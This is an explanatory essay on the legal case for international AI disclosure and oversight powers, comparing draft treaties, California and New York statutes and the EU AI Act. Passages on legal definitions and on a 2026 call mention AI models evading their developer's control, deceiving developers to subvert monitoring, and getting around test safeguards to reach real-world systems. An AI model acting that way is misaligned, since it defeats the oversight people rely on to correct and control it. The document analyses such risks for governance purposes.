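# Catastrophic risk as the legal justification for international AI disclosure and oversight powers

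## What powers an AI treaty would create and why they need a justification

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give foreign governments, or an international body acting for them, legal rights over work now done inside private companies under national law. No worldwide treaty of this kind exists, though researchers have drafted some. In September 2026, a group of 22 political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Supporters usually justify such rights by the harm AI could do, from a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help to war or human extinction. The legal effect of this justification is a separate question from whether it is true.

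An AI treaty would create two kinds of powers, disclosure and oversight. A disclosure power entitles its holder to information, such as notice of a training run, test results or an incident report. An oversight power entitles its holder to check or direct conduct, for example by evaluating a model, inspecting a site or ordering a halt. Both mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, and each legal text that uses the term defines how large the harm must be. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

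### How international law binds states

The world has no legislature that could impose these powers on every state. International law comes mainly from treaties and custom, which bind states in different ways.

Treaties depend on the consent of states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and interpreting them. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the outside state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it assents to a right until it indicates otherwise. An AI treaty could therefore offer incident warnings to every country,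 but it could not by itself oblige a country outside the treaty to let inspectors in.

This rule is among the most settled in international law. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel rule for international organisations, notes that the International Law Commission's drafters hardly disputed the principle and spent their time on its consequences and exceptions. An outsider can still agree to inspection separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Taiwan, which is outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

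Custom is the general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. It binds states generally, whether or not they have signed anything, though a state that objected consistently while a rule was forming may be exempt. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognises that a treaty rule can become custom and so bind states outside the treaty. The United States, for example, never ratified the Convention but regards many of its rules as custom. Under Article 43, a state that withdraws from a treaty keeps any duty that international law imposes on it independently of that treaty. A government that left an AI treaty would no longer have to accept its inspections, but would still have any duty under custom to prevent harm to its neighbours.

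### The powers, from least to most intrusive

Six powers recur in the proposals. Each places a legal obligation on the state that hosts the developer, because the state is the party to the treaty, but the developer bears much of the burden in practice.

| Power | Kind | What the developer bears | What the host state bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Disclosure | Reveals its plans before it starts | Must collect the notices and pass them on |
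| Incident reporting | Disclosure | Admits failures, at a cost in reputation and perhaps in liability | Tells other states that something went wrong on its territory |
| Disclosure of test results | Disclosure | Gives up confidential findings about its product | May reveal capabilities of military value |
| Independent model evaluation | Oversight | Opens the model itself to outsiders | Lets outsiders probe a strategic asset |
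| Site inspection | Oversight | Opens data centres, records and staff | Admits foreign officials to its territory |
| Order to halt | Oversight | Stops work and carries the loss | Gives up the last word over an industry |

Most of these powers appear in some form in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Above that level, its government would have to report the run before it began and provide all the code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the computing. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the treaty's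 technical body authorises an exception. Some existing models already exceed that ceiling, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which the draft estimates at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The technical body could also demand copies of a model during training and pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would be under continuous on-site verification. To check suspected secret sites, a party that suspects a breach could request a challenge inspection in another party's territory. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and no party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Incident reporting is the least developed part, and the closest provisions are a duty to report and stop any illegal training run that a party discovers, and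 a channel for researchers who come across forbidden results by accident.

Other designs are milder but still include the power to pause development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a computing threshold that triggers audits instead of a ban. The audits would cover the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

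The order in the table is rough, since "notice" in the draft by Scher and colleagues includes the entire training code, which many developers would guard more closely than their test results. The lower powers also tend to lead to the higher ones. A rival government has little use for a test report it cannot check, and one of the three policy goals that Scher and Thiergart examine in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is verifying that model evaluations are authentic. Such verification seems hard to do without some access to the model or the machines, so a state that agrees only to disclosure should probably expect a request for oversight later.

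A company is not a party to a treaty, so these powers reach a developer through its government. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct forbidden training and not to permit it to "any entity within its jurisdiction". For the accompanying limits on research, each party must also empower a national agency, change its statutes where necessary and penalise violators. The developer therefore faces its own country's regulator and courts. If the legislature never passes the statute, or a court strikes it down, the developer may lawfully refuse to cooperate. Its government would still be in breach, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse.

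One provision could let the treaty's governing council, at first only the United States and China, act without a national order. Chips might carry a remote off-switch that would let the council disable them when it could not verify compliance. The host state would have consented to this by joining the treaty, but the developer might have no national order to appeal.

As Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out, treaty inspectors answer to governments, whereas people doing comparable safety work inside AI companies answer to a board and a chief executive in a competitive market. A treaty would not change this without national statutes to implement it.

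### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI treaty with some or all of these powers is in force. State A is a party and hosts a developer that is training a very capable model. State B is also a party but has no AI industry. It receives a leaked test report suggesting that the model could help someone make a pathogen. State C hosts a rival developer and has not joined the treaty.

B's officials cannot tell from the report alone whether it is genuine, whether the tests were sound or whether the developer has since fixed the problem. They would presumably request the full results first, then press for an evaluation by people they trust, and seek a halt if the worst interpretation of the report proved correct. B has a stake in the answer even though it has no laboratory of its own, because a pathogen can cross borders. A's officials worry about protecting the developer's secrets, and that C would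 gain a lead with every month of delay.

How much B could do depends on the treaty's text. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, B could request a challenge inspection, but ordering one would require a consensus of the governing council. B might have more leverage as a customer. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries outside the leading pair combine their markets and admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits.

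### Why consent does not settle the matter

A treaty does not need a stated reason to be binding. A state that ratifies an AI treaty has agreed to its inspections, and as far as validity is concerned, nobody owes that state a further reason. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* voids a treaty that a state obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force (Article 52) or that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart (Article 53). Neither article requires the parties to have had a good reason for what they agreed.

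But A first has to agree, and states are far from agreeing. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, one cause is that monitoring to assure other parties of compliance may also expose sensitive information, so more transparency means less security. Governments have also backed conflicting approaches. In the same month as the leaders' call for a possible new institution, the Group of 20 unanimously endorsed non-binding American guidelines against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Australia, Canada and Germany supported both the call and the guidelines, while the United States and China did not sign the call.

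A stated reason must therefore first persuade governments to join, and advocates use the gravest one available. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in *Persuasion*, bases its case on the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues would also reserve AI chips largely for parties to the treaty, which would give even a government that doubted the danger a motive to join. But a government that joined for the chips could leave once it could make its own, so their draft restricts sales of chip-making equipment.

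A treaty's stated justification also affects how its powers are interpreted. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and the preamble counts as context. The preamble by Scher and colleagues opens with alarm at "the deaths of all people", and the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If the power to pause "worrisome" training were applied to State A, its lawyers could argue that the treaty exists to stop superintelligence, and that a model which helps a person with laboratory work is a lesser danger that the parties left to national law. B's lawyers would answer that help with a pathogen is worrisome in the ordinary sense. B seems to have the better argument, because a treaty's purpose guides how its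 words are read but does not replace them. Still, B would have avoided the dispute if the preamble had named biological misuse.

The treaty's purpose also affects how other parties can respond to a breach. Under Article 60, violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose is a material breach, which can entitle other parties to suspend the treaty. If the purpose is to prevent extinction, filing a late incident report about a cyberattack may not be a material breach.

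The choice of a treaty's stated purpose therefore involves a trade-off between recruiting states and limiting powers. Scher and colleagues observe that a halt could also attract governments that do not fear an AI takeover but care about mass unemployment, war or misuse. Listing all these aims in the preamble might bring in more states, but it would also support a broader reading of every power in the treaty, and cautious states would notice. The trade-off is harder in a framework convention, which sets general obligations first and leaves the details to later protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas favour this form for AI, with specific obligations where states already agree. On other subjects, the parties would have to rely on the stated purpose until they negotiated a protocol. Villalobos and Maas also find that most proposals for new AI institutions lack a detailed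 analysis of treaty design.

Third, a state may need the justification to defend its treaty measures against other rules. Suppose the AI treaty obliges state A to refuse chips to non-parties, including state C, but A and C both belong to a trade agreement that forbids such refusals. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when one state is party to both treaties and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs between them. A therefore cannot rely on the AI treaty against C and has to find an exception in the trade agreement. Trade agreements commonly allow exceptions for security or for the protection of life and health, and a state that invokes one generally has to connect its measure to that aim.

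State A's own developer may raise a similar challenge in domestic court. It could claim that a halt takes its property, or that inspection of its servers exposes its users' private data. A court weighing such a claim will look for a public purpose serious enough to warrant the intrusion. A's consent to the treaty is a promise to other states, so it does little to justify the burden on the company.

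The last purpose of a justification concerns State C, which is not a party to the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council could request information from non-parties, and parties would undertake to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, these promises among the parties create no duty for C without its consent, even if C's developer is the more dangerous of the two. A legal claim on C would have to rest on customary international law or another treaty that C has joined, and the size and likelihood of the harm could be relevant to that claim.

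## What counts as a catastrophic risk in law

International law has no settled definition of catastrophic risk. The nearest models for a treaty are the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union (EU), which differ on how large the harm must be and how it must come about.

### Four definitions

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

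- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the term "critical harm", for which MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives a threshold of 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. A March 2026 amendment replaced that term with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches SB 53's almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

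The 50-person threshold looks like a legislative compromise, because an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 for the California State Assembly gives the threshold as "more than 100 people."

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) uses the term "systemic risk" instead, and its definition in Article 3(65) sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be possible for the risk to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products and services that other firms build on it.

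The concept of existential risk comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2002, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

| Term | Harm | Size | Causal link | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Developer's activity materially contributes; single incident; one of the listed kinds of model conduct | "Foreseeable and material"; no figure |
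| Catastrophic risk (RAISE Act as amended) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, or effects of the models' reach | Significant impact on the EU market; able to spread at scale | Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | Harm actual or reasonably foreseeable; no figure |
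| Existential risk (Bostrom) | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | All of humanity and its future | None; any cause counts | None; the risk need only threaten the outcome |

The American statutes also exclude risks from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A treaty could hardly copy the exclusion for government activity. Every party would want it for its own government, and military AI, which other states may fear most, would then fall outside the treaty.

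Bostrom's definition would be hard to apply as a legal test. Greaves shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is difficult even to say what has to survive. "Intelligent and sentient life on Earth" seems a better candidate than the human species, but if people had moved to equally good settlements on other planets, an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. A preamble can leave such questions open, but an inspector or a court would need elements that somebody can prove. The statutes supply those elements, but the harm they define is much smaller.

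### How likely the harm must be

None of the four definitions gives a minimum probability. The EU comes closest to providing a method, because Article 3(2) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

A similar idea appears in the International Law Commission's (2001) draft articles on preventing harm that lawful activities in one state may cause in another. The Commission is the United Nations body that codifies and develops international law. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. They attach duties such as notification and consultation to any activity that carries a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm",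 so when the duties begin depends on what that phrase means.

Article 2 defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of "disastrous" harm. The International Law Commission treats these as the two ends of a spectrum. The threshold depends on the combined effect of probability and magnitude, so the worse the harm would be, the less likely it has to be. A very low probability of merely significant harm falls outside the definition; without that limit, states would owe duties over virtually any activity.

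"Significant" harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property, and that effect must be objectively measurable. An AI accident could therefore cause significant harm in a neighbouring state with far fewer casualties than California's threshold of 50.

For AI, the provision on disastrous harm probably matters more than the one on likely harm. A state would struggle to show that the worst outcomes are likely, because there is no record from which to estimate their probability. No AI model has caused a pandemic, for example, and any single developer can plausibly reply that its own model will probably never contribute to one. In the hypothetical case, state B could concede this about the developer in state A but argue that a small chance of a disastrous outbreak is enough. The International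 Law Commission associates such low-probability, disastrous harm with ultra-hazardous activities, whose dangers rarely materialise but are grave when they do.

B would still have to show that the small chance was real. The articles judge risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so it does not matter whether the developer underestimated its model's danger or was unaware of it. Harm that no informed observer could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk. The assessment can change as knowledge improves, so a model that seemed safe at its release could come within the articles once researchers discover what it can do. But the International Law Commission put no number on "low" or "disastrous", so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about which models meet it.

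Another limit, which may matter more for AI, is that Article 1 covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commentary explains that the harm must flow from the physical nature of the activity and not from an intervening policy decision. In its example, the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident is covered, but the existence of the weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in war. An AI system that damages a power grid through a malfunction seems closer to the accidental explosion, while a model that a terrorist uses to design a pathogen seems closer to weapons that somebody decides to fire. B could answer that the limit was meant to exclude harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, and that a private person's crime is not such a policy. The 2001 commentary does not settle the point.

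### Three test cases

The definitions concern risks, so the test is whether a foreseeable risk of each event would meet them.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | International Law Commission's articles | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack with large financial losses and no deaths | Only above $1 billion, and only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control | Probably | Doubtful without physical damage | No |
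| Engineered outbreak that kills 100 people | Yes, if a frontier model gives expert-level help | Probably | Arguable if it crosses a border | No |
| Gradual loss of human control with no single incident | No, unless it makes a later large incident foreseeable | Arguable | Doubtful | Yes, if permanent |

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find flaws in banking software and steals $3 billion. The attack falls outside the American definition if gang members direct each step, because humans supervised the model, but probably falls inside it if they start the model and leave it to work alone. The victims lose the same amount either way, and lawyers would argue over how much supervision is "meaningful". Both American statutes disregard losses in equity value, so a collapse in the banks' share prices would not count towards the $1 billion minimum, although the stolen money presumably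 would. The EU definition has no condition about human oversight and no minimum loss. A regulator there would have to show that the danger was specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale, which seems achievable when many firms run the same software.

The outbreak fits the American statutes better. It passes the threshold of 50, and the provision on weapons applies even if a human is in charge throughout. The developer's best defence is probably that the model only repeated public information. That would be hard to argue if the model had combined scattered findings and corrected the user's mistakes, since the exclusion requires the information to be available in a "substantially similar form". In the EU, harm to public health qualifies only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. An outbreak confined to another continent might not have one, though nobody assessing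 a pathogen in advance could be confident it would stay there.

Gradual loss of control is the hardest case for a statute. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time until people could no longer take them back, without a disaster ever occurring. SB 53 lists a model that evades its developer's control, but the evasion has to be part of a single incident with mass casualties or $1 billion in losses. A regulator could argue that each transfer of control makes such an incident more foreseeable, but that argument fails if the feared outcome is a world in which nobody is killed and humans have no say. The statutes also require developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But this duty applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the definition of catastrophic risk requires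 a single incident.

The EU definition covers gradual loss of control better than the American statutes do, because it includes harm to society as a whole and does not require an incident. However, the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, which would exclude a loss of control that happened through thousands of ordinary systems. Bostrom's definition covers the case whatever the cause, provided that the loss is permanent and drastic. The American statutes therefore give the least coverage to the case that best fits the existential definition.

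### The gap in scale

People use "catastrophic" both for harm to 50 people, which is California's threshold, and for harm to the world's entire population of about 8 billion, which is 160 million times as many.

Evidence that an AI model could help kill 50 people does not establish that it could cause human extinction. If tests show that a model gives a novice expert-level help with a pathogen, they may establish a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths. To establish a risk of extinction, an advocate would also have to show that the pathogen could spread worldwide, that medicine and quarantine would fail, and that no group of survivors could recover. Conversely, even good reasons to think that a future superintelligence could kill everyone would not show that a particular model in training today could help kill 50 people.

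A larger potential harm lowers the probability that a state must show, but the state must still show one. If the test were only probability multiplied by magnitude, almost any chance of extinction would meet a threshold set at 50 deaths, because a 1 in 160 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 50 expected deaths. But no evaluation of a model could distinguish a chance that small from no chance at all, and the International Law Commission's definition requires a risk that an informed observer could appreciate.

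The danger for an AI treaty is that its legal test may not match its justification. Suppose a treaty justified by the risk of extinction, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, applied its powers to any model that met California's definition. Most uses of those powers would then concern harms far smaller than the one that persuaded states to join. In the hypothetical case, the leaked report about help with a pathogen is evidence for California's kind of catastrophe but very little evidence for extinction.

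### Computing power as a proxy

Nobody can measure any of these risks before a model exists, so laws attach duties to something easier to observe. The most common trigger, or fact that brings a power into operation, is the amount of computing used in training. In California and New York, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reflects the law as of July 2026. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. It would also be far above the 10²⁴ ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

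SB 53 indicates why legislators like computing thresholds. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition each year, favouring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A computing threshold fits these criteria well because it is a single figure, developers must plan and pay for computing in advance, and large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but a developer can run them only once a model exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill.

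Computing is a flawed trigger because it measures what goes into a model. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk, but a predictor can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones, such as a model that a developer trained wastefully or one that writes well but knows little biology. The International Law Commission saw a similar problem when it declined to attach a list of dangerous activities to its articles, because technology would soon make the list out of date and an activity's risk depends mostly on its application, context and manner of operation.

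A computing threshold also misses dangerous models. Better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the EU and the American thresholds. California's legislature concedes in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. A specialised tool for designing viruses could fall outside the American statutes however much computing it used, because they cover only models built for general use. SB 53's protection for safety staff at frontier developers is wider than its threshold, and applies when they report catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models.

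Even a direct test of capability can miss a dangerous model if the test measures capability relative to other models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that could help make a pathogen when it was at the frontier can still do so after other models surpass it, but it may no longer meet that definition.

The EU tries to correct for these errors by requiring the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve, and by letting it designate models that fall below them. The criteria for designation, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, whether it handles inputs such as biological sequences, and its reach. The act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.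 Reach reasonably indicates economic importance, but it is a poor sign of danger because a single user is enough to start an outbreak.

A power to designate which models are covered makes the law harder to evade but less predictable. In an AI treaty, whoever held a similar power could extend disclosure and inspection requirements to new models without asking the parties to consent again. States would probably bargain over that power at least as hard as over the numerical threshold.

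## How AI laws, declarations and draft treaties justify their powers

Laws, declarations and draft treaties on advanced AI usually name a danger and create a power, or at least make a request, in response. They differ more in how they explain why the danger justifies that response, and some barely explain it.

Nine texts cover most of the approaches so far, and two of them are law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act set out the European Commission's main powers to investigate and correct general-purpose models.

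Four of the texts are political and date from the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a United Nations (UN) convention on 26 September, as reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). Political leaders and company executives signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. The UN and Barbados closed a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November with a call for talks, as reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026).

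Researchers wrote the remaining three, and no government has adopted them. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025.

| Text | Danger | Power or request | Reasoning that joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
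| Council of Europe convention | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each state must manage the risks at home | Duties should match the severity and probability of harm |
| EU AI Act, Articles 90 to 93 | Systemic risk | Commission may demand information, evaluate a model and have it recalled | Stronger grounds allow stronger measures |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Requests testing, incident sharing and study of a new institution | Recent incidents suggest that development may outpace control |
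| Singapore's proposal | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, social disruption | Suggests exploring a framework convention | Risks cross borders, so rules should too |
| Paris Declaration | Misuse, including for weapons; loss of control | Developers promise disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | No single actor can manage the risks |
| Bridgetown call | Cyberattacks, outages, developers' own warnings | Requests talks on a risk management framework | Safety has to keep pace with the technology |
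| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Extinction and other dangers of advanced AI | Ban on training above a threshold | Computing stands in for danger |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Audits above a threshold, with a power to pause | A finding of unacceptable risk justifies a pause |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | "The deaths of all people" | Ban, monitoring and inspection | Nobody knows where the danger begins, so states should stop well short of it |

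### The two binding texts

The Framework Convention is about human rights and was not designed for catastrophes. Article 16 requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and probable the harm is, and each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. A model that could help start a pandemic threatens the right to life, so a party could rely on these duties to regulate such a model.

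Article 3, however, excludes much of what an AI treaty would need to cover. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion would usually cover a frontier model in training. The exception for testing may be significant, since the Finnish-Norwegian call refers to AI systems that recently got around test safeguards and gained access to real-world systems.

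The convention also gives no state the power to check another state's developers. Parties supervise their own developers and report on their efforts to a conference of the parties. In the hypothetical case, state B could raise the leaked test report at that conference but could not demand the full results. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States signed in September 2024, but signing alone does not oblige it to carry out the convention's duties.

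The AI Act goes much further, because it gives a body above the member states direct powers over companies. Suppose that the developer in state A sells its model in the EU, and that the leaked report reaches the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Commission. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** The panel may send the Commission's AI Office a reasoned alert if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk.
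2. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission may demand the documentation that the act requires the developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code.
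4. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission may request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses one of these requests risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act has the clearest reasoning of the nine texts, because it generally requires stronger grounds for more intrusive measures. Suspicion is enough for an alert, but the Commission can order risk reduction only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. However, the Commission may request information without any alert, and Article 93 requires serious concern for risk reduction but not for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would presumably argue that a recall, as the harsher measure, cannot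 require less proof than risk reduction, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support that argument.

Courts have had little chance to settle such points because the Commission could not begin enforcing these provisions until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can have a model taken off the EU market, but Article 93 of the act gives it no express power to stop a training run in another country.

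### The political texts of 2026

None of the four political texts creates a binding power. The Finnish-Norwegian call comes closest to describing one. Its signatories cite the recent incidents and the warnings of scientists and executives that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. They then make three requests:

- companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators;
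- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents;
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Garekar reported that the call seeks "binding international government oversight", but the call does not contain the word "binding". The closest word it uses is "mandatory", which appears only in the request to companies. The signatories do not specify who would impose the testing, so a company that made testing mandatory under its own protocol could claim to have satisfied the request. Even if two states had signed the call, neither could use it to obtain the other's test results.

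The third request contains the most original idea. A capability, rather than an amount of computing or an incident, would trigger a meeting of states. This is a very mild power, but a state that had to attend would find it harder to claim ignorance of the danger.

At the launch, 22 people signed for 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States and China were not among the first signatories of this call or of the Paris Declaration.

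Singapore had joined the call days before its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, addressed the UN General Assembly. He urged states to explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He named graver dangers than those in the call: loss of control over autonomous systems, biological and other weapons of mass destruction in the hands of rogue actors, and widespread political and economic disruption. He thought it was too late to halt development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and asked instead for testing before deployment, limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework at the same session.

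The Paris Declaration is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It justifies cooperation on the grounds that frontier models cross borders and no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

The companies' commitments are more specific than anything in the Finnish-Norwegian call, but they are heavily qualified. Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, which seems to let developers decide when an evaluation is due. They also promise mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training. These mechanisms are the closest thing to a halt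 in any of the four texts, but the developers would control them.

The declaration leaves oversight with "competent national authorities". On sharing incident information across borders, the signatories agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". State B would therefore gain little from the declaration unless State A's government or the developer chose to share what it knew.

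Nine governments signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. On 20 November, Global Issues reported totals of 17 states and 10 developers. Three days later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put them at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica.

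At Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Military uses were not on the agenda. The Berliner Zeitung described the closing document as a political appeal by the two hosts and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

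In his opening speech, Guterres cited recent outages and cyberattacks along with the leading developers' warnings of potential existential risks, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). He said governments had a responsibility to take those warnings seriously, but did not claim that they were correct. That is enough to justify talks and perhaps testing, but it would be a weak basis for halting anyone's work.

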